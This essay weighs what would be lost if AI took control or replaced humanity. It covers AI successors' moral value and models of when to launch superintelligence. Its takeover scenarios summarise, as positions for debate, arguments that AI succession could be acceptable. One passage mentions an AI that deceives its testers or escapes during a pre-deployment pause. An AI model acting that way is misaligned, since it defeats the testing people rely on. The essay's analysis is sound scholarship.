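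Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, stresses the value of mathematical results in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on the website Proofs and Prompts. He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He thinks that if truths have value whether or not we can understand them, we should welcome machines that find more of them. He points out that working out longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody mourns it now that we have GPS. The comparison is good for results people want to use, but weaker for pure mathematics, which many people study because they want to know why something is true.

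Other mathematicians care most about the achievement. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) profiles Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and co-wrote the taxonomy of omnicidal futures with Andrew Critch. He most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, which no machine can do for him. Plus Magazine (2026) reports that he expects AI to become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions, and that he told his audience it was all right to grieve for what would be lost. Gowers declined to sign the declaration partly because he thinks many mathematicians, himself included, don't put understanding first. Some want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems.

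If appreciation matters most, the result depends on what people do with AI's proofs. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) contends that AI can state new truths while adding almost nothing to our collective understanding. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh warns that his colleagues may lose direct experience of understanding. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson would give academic credit for explanations that show why someone would think of an idea, as universities now do for new proofs. In the other response on Proofs and Prompts, Levent Doğan questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proofs without improving at the rest of mathematics. If AI becomes a superb teacher, people could understand more mathematics than they ever did on their own.

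The table applies these distinctions to different futures.

| Future | New results | Human achievement | Human appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stay in control and AI does most of the research | Continue | Shrinks | Continues if people study the results |
| AI takes control and people survive | Continue where they serve the AI's goals | Shrinks at least as much | Depends on what the AI lets people learn |
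| People go extinct and AI continues the research | Continue, but no human knows them | Ends | Ends |
| People go extinct and research stops | End | Ends | Ends |

The loss from disempowerment is the difference between the top row and one of the lower rows. Comparing a lower row with the world before AI could prove theorems would exaggerate the loss, because much of the human achievement may disappear even if humans keep control of AI. Counting lives that another catastrophe would have ended anyway would exaggerate the loss of life in the same way.

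AI seems a better substitute for people in science than in art. A theorem is equally true whoever proves it, but a poem about grief may matter partly because its author has grieved, and many readers would care whether a widow or a machine had written the same poem. Mogensen describes philosophers who emphasise conserving valuable things that already exist, including humanity. On that view, replacing humanity with something that made better art would still be a loss. Whether an AI could enjoy its own music is part of the question of how much AI successors' lives would be worth.

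### What survivors without power could still make

People living under AI control could still sing, paint, tell jokes and prove theorems for pleasure. Chess players kept playing after computers became unbeatable. Gowers learned a lot from trying to prove a case of Fermat's Last Theorem that Leonhard Euler had settled more than 200 years earlier, and would have learned just as much if a machine had settled it.

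Captivity doesn't always stop great work. Olivier Messiaen wrote most of his *Quartet for the End of Time* in a German prisoner-of-war camp, where he and three other prisoners first performed it in January 1941. But he relied on a guard for paper and pencils. People under AI control would depend on similar goodwill, and they would need much more of it to get a telescope or a particle accelerator.

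Knutzen imagines humanity reaching the end of its cultural development a million years from now. People still have friends, make art and contemplate the quantum world, so their lives can be full of meaning, but nothing important changes any more. A gentle AI takeover might lead to something similar much sooner. The AI could answer people's unfinished questions, which would satisfy anyone who only wanted to know the answers, but not someone who wanted humanity to work them out.

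The loss of art might depend less on the number of survivors than the loss of lives does. Classical Athens produced Sophocles and Plato from a population of perhaps 300,000. Even a million survivors might sustain a great deal of art if the AI left them free to argue, travel and teach their children.

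## Deciding whether the lives of AI successors offset the loss

Unlike an asteroid, AIs that wiped out humanity might go on to spread to other stars and create billions of new minds. If these *AI successors* had good lives, their wellbeing could make up for part of the loss.

Some people would welcome AI successors. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that the idea of AI succeeding humanity has gradually gained momentum. Some "AI successionists" explicitly oppose harming people. Others hold more extreme positions, such as the founders of Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to create a religion that worshipped an AI god. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps public arguments about AI risk, includes the views of optimists who expect machines to carry humanity's legacy to other planets. But someone who dreads being replaced can still think that the successors' lives would have some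 value.

### Barnett's argument

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, uses this possibility to challenge a common argument for delaying AI. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. People who want to delay AI often argue that extinction would destroy nearly all the value of the long-term future, so that even a small reduction in the risk is worth a great deal.
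2. That is true of an asteroid, which would leave no civilisation.
3. AIs that replaced humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own.
4. An impartial utilitarian counts wellbeing equally whoever has it, so the AIs' wellbeing counts as much as people's.
5. There is no strong reason to expect an AI civilisation to contain less wellbeing than a human one.
6. So anyone who thinks replacement by AI would be as bad as an empty universe is probably relying on a preference for the human species.

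Barnett still thinks extinction by AI would be very bad, mainly because it would kill everyone alive, and he supports work on aligning AI for their sake. He doubts only other people's view that losing humanity's future would be a much larger loss than those deaths.

A total utilitarian will find it hard to reject step 4, so most of the dispute is about step 5.

### Whether the successors would be conscious

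If only experiences matter, an AI that feels nothing has no wellbeing to count. (Some utilitarians count satisfied preferences instead, and might count an AI's preferences even if it weren't conscious.)

Barnett suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sufficiently sophisticated minds. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a very simple worm that lived more than 500 million years ago, yet many people think both are conscious. If they are right, consciousness has evolved at least twice, in very different brains. Barnett also cites global workspace theory, which holds that a mind is conscious when it makes information available to many of its specialised parts at once, as a computer could.

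The octopus is weaker evidence for AI sentience than it looks, because octopuses and humans both descend from animals that had to find food and avoid injury, while developers build AI in a very different way. Barnett expects AIs that work in the physical world to face similar pressures, but AIs might cope with them without feeling anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that outcome is more likely. In *Losing the Future*, another online supplement to their book, they guess that efficient thinking doesn't require consciousness. The chess computer Deep Blue chose its moves by estimating its chances of winning, and pleasure and pain wouldn't have made it play better. An AI that started out unconscious would probably have no reason to make itself conscious, and a conscious AI might remove its consciousness if being conscious served none of its goals. They stress that this is a guess.

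Yudkowsky and Soares also argue more generally that a particular feature of minds will last into the distant future mainly if something in control wants it to. People would probably choose a future with happiness, wonder and care for one another. An AI that didn't value these things for their own sake might enclose every star within ten thousand light years to harvest the energy, with nobody there to enjoy the result. Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at "significantly less than" 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy consciousness lower still.

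Consciousness can still persist as a by-product. Farmers breed chickens for meat, and the cheapest way to get it has involved an animal that can probably feel. AIs might create conscious workers for similar reasons. But the example gives little reason to expect those workers to have good lives, and a superintelligence would be much better than a farmer at designing out whatever it didn't need, possibly including consciousness.

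### Whether they would have good lives

Barnett argues that AIs with strange goals needn't have empty lives. Someone who wants a luxury watch can be happy to get one, even though owning a watch is no nobler than making a paperclip. Conscious AIs could likewise take satisfaction in making paperclips. He also doubts that AIs would want anything so odd, because developers train them largely on human writing, which is full of ideas about what is valuable.

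Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Barnett quotes, thinks people who expect to be happy for their AI descendants are picturing them as children, when they could just as accurately picture them as corporations. For example, an automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising something like profit.

In the discussion under Barnett's essay, Ryan Greenblatt objects that someone who set out to create good lives could get far more wellbeing out of a given computer than would arise as a side effect of ordinary economic work. He argues that the value of either future therefore depends mostly on how much of its resources go to people or AIs who are trying to create good lives. He expects thoughtful humans to end up closer to his own values than AIs that had seized power would.

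Barnett replies that humans don't try very hard to create happiness either. Few are utilitarians, and most spend their money on themselves and their families. They would rather leave a wilderness alone than fill it with happy minds. He thinks that when humans do create conscious beings, it is most often to use them, for example as food. He also sees no reason why happiness an AI seeks for itself should count for less than happiness created out of altruism.

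The successors could also be miserable. Another commenter suggests that fear and stress might be useful even to very intelligent minds, so AIs might feel them for much of their working lives. This could also happen under human control. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be very hard to keep them from threatening us without mistreating them. If people stayed in charge of a trillion unhappy AI workers, an estimate of the value of the human future should subtract the workers' suffering, just as it should subtract the suffering of farmed chickens.

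### Equal ignorance isn't equal value

Barnett finds reasons for and against aligning AI with human preferences and concludes that, for a total utilitarian, doing so is plausibly about neutral. But not knowing what AIs would do with the future isn't a reason to value their future as highly as ours.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, uses a toy model to show why he should expect an AI aligned with humanity to serve his values better than an unaligned one, even if he knows nothing about the unaligned AI's values. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values and humans hold 1,000 of them, including Shah's. The aligned AI gives each of those 1,000 sets equal weight, so Shah's gets 1/1,000. The unaligned AI has one set drawn at random from the million, so the expected weight on Shah's is 1/1,000,000, a thousand times less. The same reasoning applies to a utilitarian, since some humans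 are utilitarians.

The factor of a thousand depends on the AI's values being random, which Barnett denies. Suppose there is a 50% chance that training on human writing leads an unaligned AI to choose from the same 1,000 sets that humans hold. The expected weight on Shah's values is then

0.5 × 1/1,000 + 0.5 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1/2,000,

and the aligned AI is only about twice as good. So the model is a good argument against treating ignorance as equality, but it can't tell us how large the gap is.

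Barnett asks whether Shah should be just as worried about future humans, since utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago and later generations might abandon it. Shah says he would be unhappy if they came to glorify war and slavery, but he expects their values to be closer to his than an unaligned AI's would be, because he shares much more background with them.

The takeover is also evidence about the AI's values. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, argues that future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person, but that an AI that seized power would probably have much worse values than AIs in general, just as the leader of a coup is unlikely to be a typical citizen. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt likewise expects a takeover to make the future much less good even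 if people survive it. The probabilities in an estimate should therefore reflect the values of AIs that would seize power, not of AIs in general.

One commenter on Barnett's essay thinks a utilitarian should support human control even while unsure which future is better, because people could still hand the universe to AI successors later if they proved worth having. Barnett answers that waiting isn't neutral, since people alive now keep dying of old age and human values stay dominant in the meantime. The option of a later handover is also worth little if people would never use it. Still, a takeover would remove that option, which is a loss for anyone who thinks people might learn something about consciousness in the next few centuries.

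### Which beings count as humanity

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include an AI. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Most people probably mean *Homo sapiens* alone. If an AI killed everyone and took our place, the three definitions would give different answers to whether humanity had gone extinct:

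| Definition of humanity | The AI is not conscious and has no moral status | The AI is conscious and has our moral status |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* alone | Extinct | Extinct |
| Greaves and MacAskill | Extinct | Survives, if the AI counts as a descendant |
| Bostrom | Survives, if a machine can count as life | Survives |

Every cell of the table includes about eight billion deaths. Two people can therefore agree that human extinction must never happen, even if one of them hopes for a future that the other would call extinction.

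People who use a wide definition can still think the result is bad. Bostrom, for example, could call a joyless AI civilisation an existential catastrophe without calling it extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki treat human extinction as existential on the assumption that no successor would preserve humanity's prospects, and ask anyone who drops that assumption to say what continuity would require. An estimate is clearest if it uses "extinction" for the end of *Homo sapiens* and lists the value of any successors on a separate line, where readers can see it and disagree with it.

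### Preferring a species and valuing particular people

Barnett calls the wish to keep humanity going for its own sake "human species preservationism", and rejects it partly because it is speciesist, meaning it favours some beings merely because of their species. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says that favouring human values over AI values is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. He would be happy to give unaligned AIs some control of the future, just as he would be with human children who didn't share his exact values.

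But people can object to being replaced without caring about species. Suppose an AI kills everyone, then raises new people from frozen embryos and teaches them nothing about our languages, religions or history. *Homo sapiens* survives, but every family, friendship and tradition has ended. Suppose instead that people gradually stop having children and adopt conscious AIs, who learn their songs, continue their debates and care for them in old age. Much of what people care about then carries on, even though the species dies out. Anyone who prefers the second future values particular people, and what they have made together, more than the species.

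*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, recommends a future rather like the second one. Shiller argues that we should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations if we can do so while sacrificing comparatively little, even if this changes who those generations are. He considers human lives far from ideal because evolution shaped us to survive and reproduce, leaving us with ageing, cruelty and desires we can't satisfy. If we could make artificial beings that had much better lives and needed fewer resources, he concludes, the decent thing would be to let them succeed us.

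Some people would miss human variety, but Shiller thinks artificial beings could be more varied than we are, and that a small number of humans could remain. He also doesn't think our flaws make us irreplaceable, because designers could give artificial beings whatever flaws would improve their lives.

Shiller rules out force and suicide, and wants humanity to end through generational replacement, with the last people living in comfort. He also assumes we could give the successors any morally relevant traits we chose, and that keeping our vices out of them would be comparatively easy. A hostile takeover would replace people against their will, and it would mean we had failed to control what the AIs valued. So someone can accept Shiller's argument and still regard a takeover as a disaster.

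Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, develops a moral theory that rejects replacement without favouring a species. It weights wellbeing by connection. From the point of view of a person or community u, the value of an outcome at a given time is

S = Σ c(i) × w(i),

where w(i) is the wellbeing of each being i, and c(i) is the share of u's pattern (its memories, relationships, projects and so on) that i carries. A utilitarian sets c at 1 for everyone who can feel, and an egoist sets it at 1 for themselves and 0 for everybody else. Hendrycks thinks it should lie between these extremes. When several beings carry the same piece of the pattern, they divide the credit for it.

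He compares a billion people with joyful lives to a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. If each person scores 50 and each AI scores 1, the AIs' outcome is better on the total view, by 100 trillion points to 50 billion. But if the people together carry a community's whole pattern, and the AIs would together carry a thousandth of it, the people are worth 1 × 50 = 50 to the community and the AIs 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. Making more AIs of the same kind wouldn't raise their value to the community, because they would divide the same thousandth into smaller shares. AIs that had built up long relationships with people would count for more.

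This weighting explains why a mayor shouldn't sell a city's parks to buy a supercomputer for an AI that turns electricity into intense euphoria, which is one of Hendrycks's examples. But it also implies that one-year-old Ida's wellbeing matters less to her community because she has few memories or relationships that nobody else has, which seems wrong. People born ten thousand years from now would share little of our history, so the weighting that discounts AI successors also makes losing these distant descendants count for less. Someone who rejects replacement on these grounds can't also count 100 trillion unlived lives at full value.

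### A worked example

In the catastrophe used earlier to compare moral theories, an AI kills 8.2 billion people and prevents 30 billion births. On the total view, the deaths account for 205 billion points of loss and the prevented births for 1,500 billion.

Suppose that, if this happened, there would be a 30% chance that the AI successors were conscious, and that conscious successors would create half the value that the missing people would have had. Unconscious ones would create none. The expected offset is

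0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, or 15% of the loss from unlived lives.

That is 225 billion points, which leaves a loss of 1,275 billion. The successors offset none of the harm to the people killed. A happy AI in 2100 doesn't give Ida back any of her 80 years, just as another child's birth wouldn't. A total utilitarian would still add the two losses and get 1,480 billion points, compared with 1,705 billion for an asteroid that did the same damage and left no successors. On that view, extinction by AI is about 13% less bad.

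The offset is smaller on theories that give unlived lives less weight, because the lives of AIs that don't exist yet are also unlived. If unlived lives count for a tenth as much as on the total view, the successors offset 22.5 billion points. On Narveson's neutrality, they offset nothing, and the loss stays at 205 billion points.

The possibility that the successors are miserable matters more. If the 30% chance that they are conscious is split into a 20% chance that their lives are good and a 10% chance that they are equally bad, the offset on the total view falls to 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. On the procreation asymmetry, which counts miserable lives but not happy ones, the successors add 75 billion points to the loss unless happy lives can cancel miserable ones.

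The expected offset could also exceed 100%. If AI successors have a 30% chance of being conscious, this happens when conscious successors would create more than about 3.3 times the value of the human future. AIs that filled the galaxy with happy minds would easily pass that threshold if the alternative was 30 billion more people on Earth. But if AI can settle the galaxy, people who kept control of equally capable AI might settle it too, and the value of the human future should include that chance. Someone who is confident that people would stay on Earth and dwindle can't appeal to that chance, and on the total view may have to accept that AI successors would be worth more than the people they replaced.

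## Weighing the loss against longer lives for people alive now

Anyone who wants to slow AI down for fear of a takeover also has to consider the lives AI might save. A *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any person, might cure most diseases and even stop ageing if it did what people wanted. If it comes later, more of the people alive today will die before it arrives.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom argued that a total utilitarian should care much more about safety than speed. Each year that humanity delays settling space wastes starlight that could support enormous numbers of people. But the stars will shine for billions of years, so a ten-year delay loses only a hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, while extinction loses all of it. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of over ten million years. Bostrom recognised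 that speed might matter more to someone who cared only about people already alive.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what follows from counting only existing people. He says that an overall judgement would also have to include other important factors.

### How much risk existing people might accept

About 170,000 people die every day, so Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play is safe.

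He assumes that people alive now would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). A healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in any year. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk at that level, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

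Suppose people must either launch a superintelligence now or never build one, and that launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

More generally, let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m₁ the chance with it. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. At a constant yearly risk m, people live for 1/m years on average, so the threshold is

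x = 1 − (q₀ m₁) / (q₁ m₀).

If life with superintelligence were also twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6%.

With 700 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would still be 94%. But if superintelligence cured some diseases without stopping ageing, and people had 60 years left instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The argument for accepting very high risks therefore depends on AI ending ageing and on the treatment reaching most people now alive.

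Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of people killed. Since a takeover might leave many people alive, he thinks even a 100% chance of misaligned superintelligence could be tolerable on his assumptions. That requires the survivors to have long lives worth living, which we can't infer from Greenblatt's estimates of deaths. If an AI instead kept everyone alive for 1,400 years, each as bad as a hoped-for year would be good, the highest acceptable chance of that outcome would be 49%, because (1 − x) × 1,400 − x × 1,400 must exceed 40.

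### Whether the thousandth year counts as much as the first

The 97% figure treats 1,400 more years of life as 35 times as valuable as 40 more years. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom therefore also calculates the threshold with a curve from health economics, in which each extra year adds a little less value than the one before. This change alone lowers the threshold only to about 93%.

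Discounting has a larger effect. If people give each year 3% less weight than the one before, 40 expected years are worth about 18 undiscounted years, and 1,400 are worth about 33. The threshold is then 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%. (If life with superintelligence is twice as good, it rises to 72%.)

McMahan's account of time-relative interests gives a reason other than impatience to discount later years. A forty-year-old may have as little in common with the person they would be in the year 3000 as one-year-old Ida has with her adult self. If every year after the first hundred counted for a tenth as much, 1,400 years would count as 230 and the threshold would fall to 83%, which is still very high.

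### How long to wait

People could also build superintelligence later, when it was safer. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year, so a risk of p₀ today becomes p₀e^(−rt) after t years. Another year of waiting makes the launch safer, but more people die of other causes first. These effects balance when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

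If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, r is 0.105 and launching becomes better than waiting once the risk falls below about 19%. People who start with a higher risk should wait until it falls to that level. If safety work removes half of the risk each year, they should wait until it reaches about 3%. If it removes only 1% a year, they should launch at a risk of 69%, because waiting lowers the risk so slowly. Delays are therefore longest when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

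The table gives the best delay for several versions of the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assuming safety work removes 10% of the risk each year.

| Version of the model | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% yearly discount | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
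| 3% discount, and life becomes twice as good | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, but extra years add less and less value | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The model probably exaggerates the loss of life from a short delay. It assumes a constant yearly death risk of 1 in 40, which means about 200 million existing people die in the first year. The real number is about 63 million, or 0.8%, because most people are far from old age. In ten years, the yearly death rate among people alive today will still be only about 0.9%. Replacing 2.5% with 0.9% in the formula lowers the acceptable risk at launch from 19% to about 7%. Someone facing a 20% risk today should then wait nine or ten years instead of eight months, even if they care only about existing people and don't discount.

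In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety work will go fastest after developers have built a superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the real system. In his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first weeks or months, then at 25% a year for about a year, and more slowly after that. The best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers can also test the system, they should deploy it sooner when it passes and wait longer when it fails.

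This plan relies on the system being harmless during the pause. An AI that could deceive its testers or escape would be dangerous as soon as it existed, and hurrying to build it would make that danger arrive sooner. A developer would also need a large enough lead over its competitors to be able to pause, and Bostrom thinks any current lead amounts to a few months.

He also says that a pause could backfire, because development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or a temporary ban might become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a ban might become permanent because AI progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart. The essay concludes that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

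Whether a pause is worthwhile for people alive now can depend on the chance that it becomes permanent. Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the risk from 20% to 7%, and 92% of existing people would survive the wait. Launching now gives them an 80% chance of 1,400 more years, or 1,120 expected years each. Pausing gives them about 1,210, but only 40 if the pause becomes permanent, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a permanent pause is below about 7.5%. Slower investment alone wouldn't stop AI forever, since chips would keep improving, but most people alive today would gain nothing from a superintelligence delayed by 80 years.

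### Old people, young people and their families

The interests of young and old people conflict, which the averages don't show. Ida has 80 years to lose, while an 80-year-old may have nine. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each of their lives, Ida would gain from an immediate launch if the risk was below 20%, and the 80-year-old would gain if it was below 69% (1 − 9/29). Ida could also wait decades for a safer system. People who are poor or ill likewise have less to lose and more to gain from a launch.

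Bostrom argues that someone who gives extra weight to people who are worse off should therefore accept a shorter delay. The opposite follows if 70 years make a full life, because the old have already had one while the young could still die before reaching that age. Bostrom rejects that idea. He thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, in a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

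People also care about their families. A grandmother might want superintelligence soon for her own sake but later for her granddaughter Ida's, while Ida's parents might want it sooner for the grandmother's. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. They may not, because many grandparents would refuse to risk a child's whole life for extra years of their own, and many of their children would agree. He also leaves out the loss to living people who want grandchildren but would never have them if no generation followed.

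### Adding the people who would never be born

Bostrom's 2026 model gives unlived lives no weight. The following extension, which isn't in his paper, adds them.

Let N be the number of existing people and F the number of life-years that future people would live. Let w be the weight of one of those years compared with a year for someone already alive. If nobody builds superintelligence, the total is 40N + wF. If people build it and survive, the total is 1,400N + wF, and if it kills everyone, the total is zero. Launching is better than never building if

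(1 − x) × (1,400N + wF) > 40N + wF,

so the highest acceptable risk is

x = 1 − (40N + wF) / (1,400N + wF).

With 8.2 billion existing people, 40N is 0.33 trillion life-years and 1,400N is 11.5 trillion. If w is zero, the threshold is 97%, as before. Thirty billion future births, with lives of 73 years each, would add 2.2 trillion life-years. If those count in full, the threshold falls to 1 − 2.5/13.7, or 82%. With 100 trillion births instead, it falls to 0.15%.

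The table applies the formula to several of the earlier birth counts. The last column assumes superintelligence raises existing people's remaining life expectancy to only 60 years.

| Future births | Future years count a tenth as much | Future years count in full | Count in full, but existing people gain only 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None counted | 97% | 97% | 33% |
| 30 billion | 95% | 82% | 6% |
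| 125 billion | 90% | 54% | 1.7% |
| 990 billion | 60% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 8 trillion | 16% | 1.9% | 0.03% |
| 100 trillion | 1.5% | 0.15% | 0.002% |

Counting future lives therefore doesn't settle the question by itself. Someone who expects humanity to shrink and never recover could count every future life in full and still accept a very high risk if AI would end ageing. With a 10% risk of extinction, launching AI is better than never building it unless the future holds more than about 1.4 trillion births, or 14 trillion if each counts for a tenth as much.

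### Background risk, births and delay

The formula uses the same F whether or not people build superintelligence. But a well-behaved superintelligence might protect humanity from wars and engineered pandemics. Suppose that without it, the 7.4% risk per century from other causes would continue and humanity could expect 125 billion more births. With it, suppose humanity would be safe and have 100 trillion. If future lives count in full, the threshold rises from 0.15% to 99.9%. Someone who gives future lives full weight could therefore favor or oppose building superintelligence, depending on whether humanity's long future depends on it.

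Longer lives would also reduce the number of births needed to keep the population the same size. For a population of 10 billion, that number is about 137 million a year if people live for 73 years and about 7 million if they live for 1,400. If the Earth could hold no more than 10 billion people, existing people's extra centuries would replace lives that other people would have had. A total utilitarian would then see no gain from longer lives in themselves, though there might be some from better health or fewer bereavements. If people instead kept having children at today's rate and found room for them, longer lives would mean a larger population, and F would rise.

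The formula also compares launching now with never building, when people could launch later. About 650 million of the people alive today would die during a ten-year delay, losing at most 0.9 trillion life-years between them. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut the extinction risk by enough to make up for that loss:

- about 8 percentage points, if only existing people count
- about 7 points, with 30 billion future births counted in full
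- about 0.01 points, with 100 trillion.

These figures leave out other dangers. At 7.4% per century, humanity has about a 0.8% chance of ending from another cause during those ten years, so with 100 trillion future births the delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.8 points to be worthwhile. That is far less than 8 points, so Bostrom's 2003 argument still holds under the most favourable assumption about what superintelligence could prevent. Someone who thinks the long future depends on superintelligence should reject a permanent ban, but can still want several decades of safety work first.

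### A deal that kills 97% of people

Critics of the 97% threshold describe a deal, equivalent in the simplest model, that would kill 97% of humanity now and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Almost anyone would think it monstrous to accept, even though the 246 million survivors would have 344 billion life-years between them, slightly more than the 328 billion that everyone would have had without the deal.

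The critics add that the gamble on superintelligence is worse than this deal for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the deal would leave survivors who could have children and rebuild, as in Parfit's 99% war, while a failed gamble would leave no one.

Bostrom replies that the simple model shows only when life expectancy would rise, not when a risk is acceptable. He adds that killing a random group of people may differ morally from allowing technology to develop. He also says that the deal would leave some people with 1,400 years and others with none, while everyone shares the same fate in the gamble, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes.

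These replies defend the paper against the charge that it recommends a 97% risk. But in the later models, the best time to launch can still come while the risk is high. With a 50% risk today and safety work that removes 5% of it each year, the best time to launch in the version without discounting is when the chance of killing everyone is still 32%. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is also weaker here than Bostrom's reply suggests, because a company that knowingly launched such a system would be exposing eight billion people to a danger it had created. Fairness does favour the gamble, but the possibility that everyone might die together is an odd reason to offer someone who hopes their children will outlive them.

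### Consent and what living people want

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Olle Häggström, who writes about AI risk, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement even for an operation that would probably lengthen the patient's life. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

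A delay leaves most people free to choose the gamble later, even though those who die during it haven't consented to it either. A failed launch would leave nobody any further choices. Consent matters whatever the risk turns out to be. A government might reasonably override a minority to prevent a great harm, as it does with quarantines, but it would need a far better reason to risk the lives of a majority who had refused.

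Häggström also argues that Bostrom leaves out much of what existing people want. They care about more than their own wellbeing, and many, including Häggström, care about future generations. He suspects that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He sees the paper's statement that it covers only one perspective as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion while policymakers act on it.

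Bostrom does say in his paper that the analysis supports no particular policy, and philosophers routinely work out what a single moral view implies. He has also replied that governments act more as if they cared about living citizens than about everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but people can care less about future generations than about themselves and still care whether there are any. The surveys described earlier suggest this attitude, since most people called extinction bad but ranked other goals above preventing it.

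In Bostrom's own model, a modest concern for the future can justify a much longer wait before launch. If the risk is 50% today and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people who want only to live as long as possible should wait 9.4 years, until the risk is 19%, which gives them about 909 expected years. If they would each give up a tenth of those years to make it more likely that humanity continues, they could wait nearly 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%. So people could want a much safer launch than the one that maximizes their own expected years without being longtermists or counting unlived lives at all.

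### Living longer without superintelligence

The choice between 40 years and 1,400 assumes that only superintelligence could end ageing in time. If there were a 10% chance that medicine would end it in time anyway, people could expect 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,400 = 176 years without superintelligence, and the threshold would fall from 97% to 87%. A 50% chance would lower the threshold to 49%.

Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough would favour a longer delay, even if people only expected it. If they were confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they could spend 50 years on safety work and lose fewer lives than a ten-year delay would take today. He also models a case in which the death rate falls to the level he expects superintelligence to achieve, as soon as superintelligence becomes possible. The best pauses then become somewhat longer with a 3% discount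 rate, and much longer in the riskiest scenarios with a rate of 1.5%.

He doesn't estimate how likely the breakthrough is, which is a serious gap given how closely he examines the pace of safety work. In his defence, research on ageing has been slow, new treatments need long trials, and a cure that came in 60 years would be too late for many people now alive. But less powerful or more specialised AI could speed up medical research without anyone launching a superintelligence, so people who want longer lives have a reason to fund that research first. If it succeeds, they will live longer and have more time to wait for a safer superintelligence.

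### Wealth without longer lives

AI might also make people much richer. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. In the simplest example in the 2023 working paper, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up", but they show how the trade-off works.

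He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or about six times average yearly consumption of about $40,000. A 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption is an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption, so a 10% gain in consumption is worth the risk. As people get richer, they have more to lose and each extra dollar helps them less. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain.

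When they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Economists often assume *log utility*, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. On that assumption, people should use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. But if extra money loses its value faster, with a *risk aversion* of 2 instead of 1, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the AI carries a 2% risk each year instead of 1%, they shouldn't use it at all in either case.

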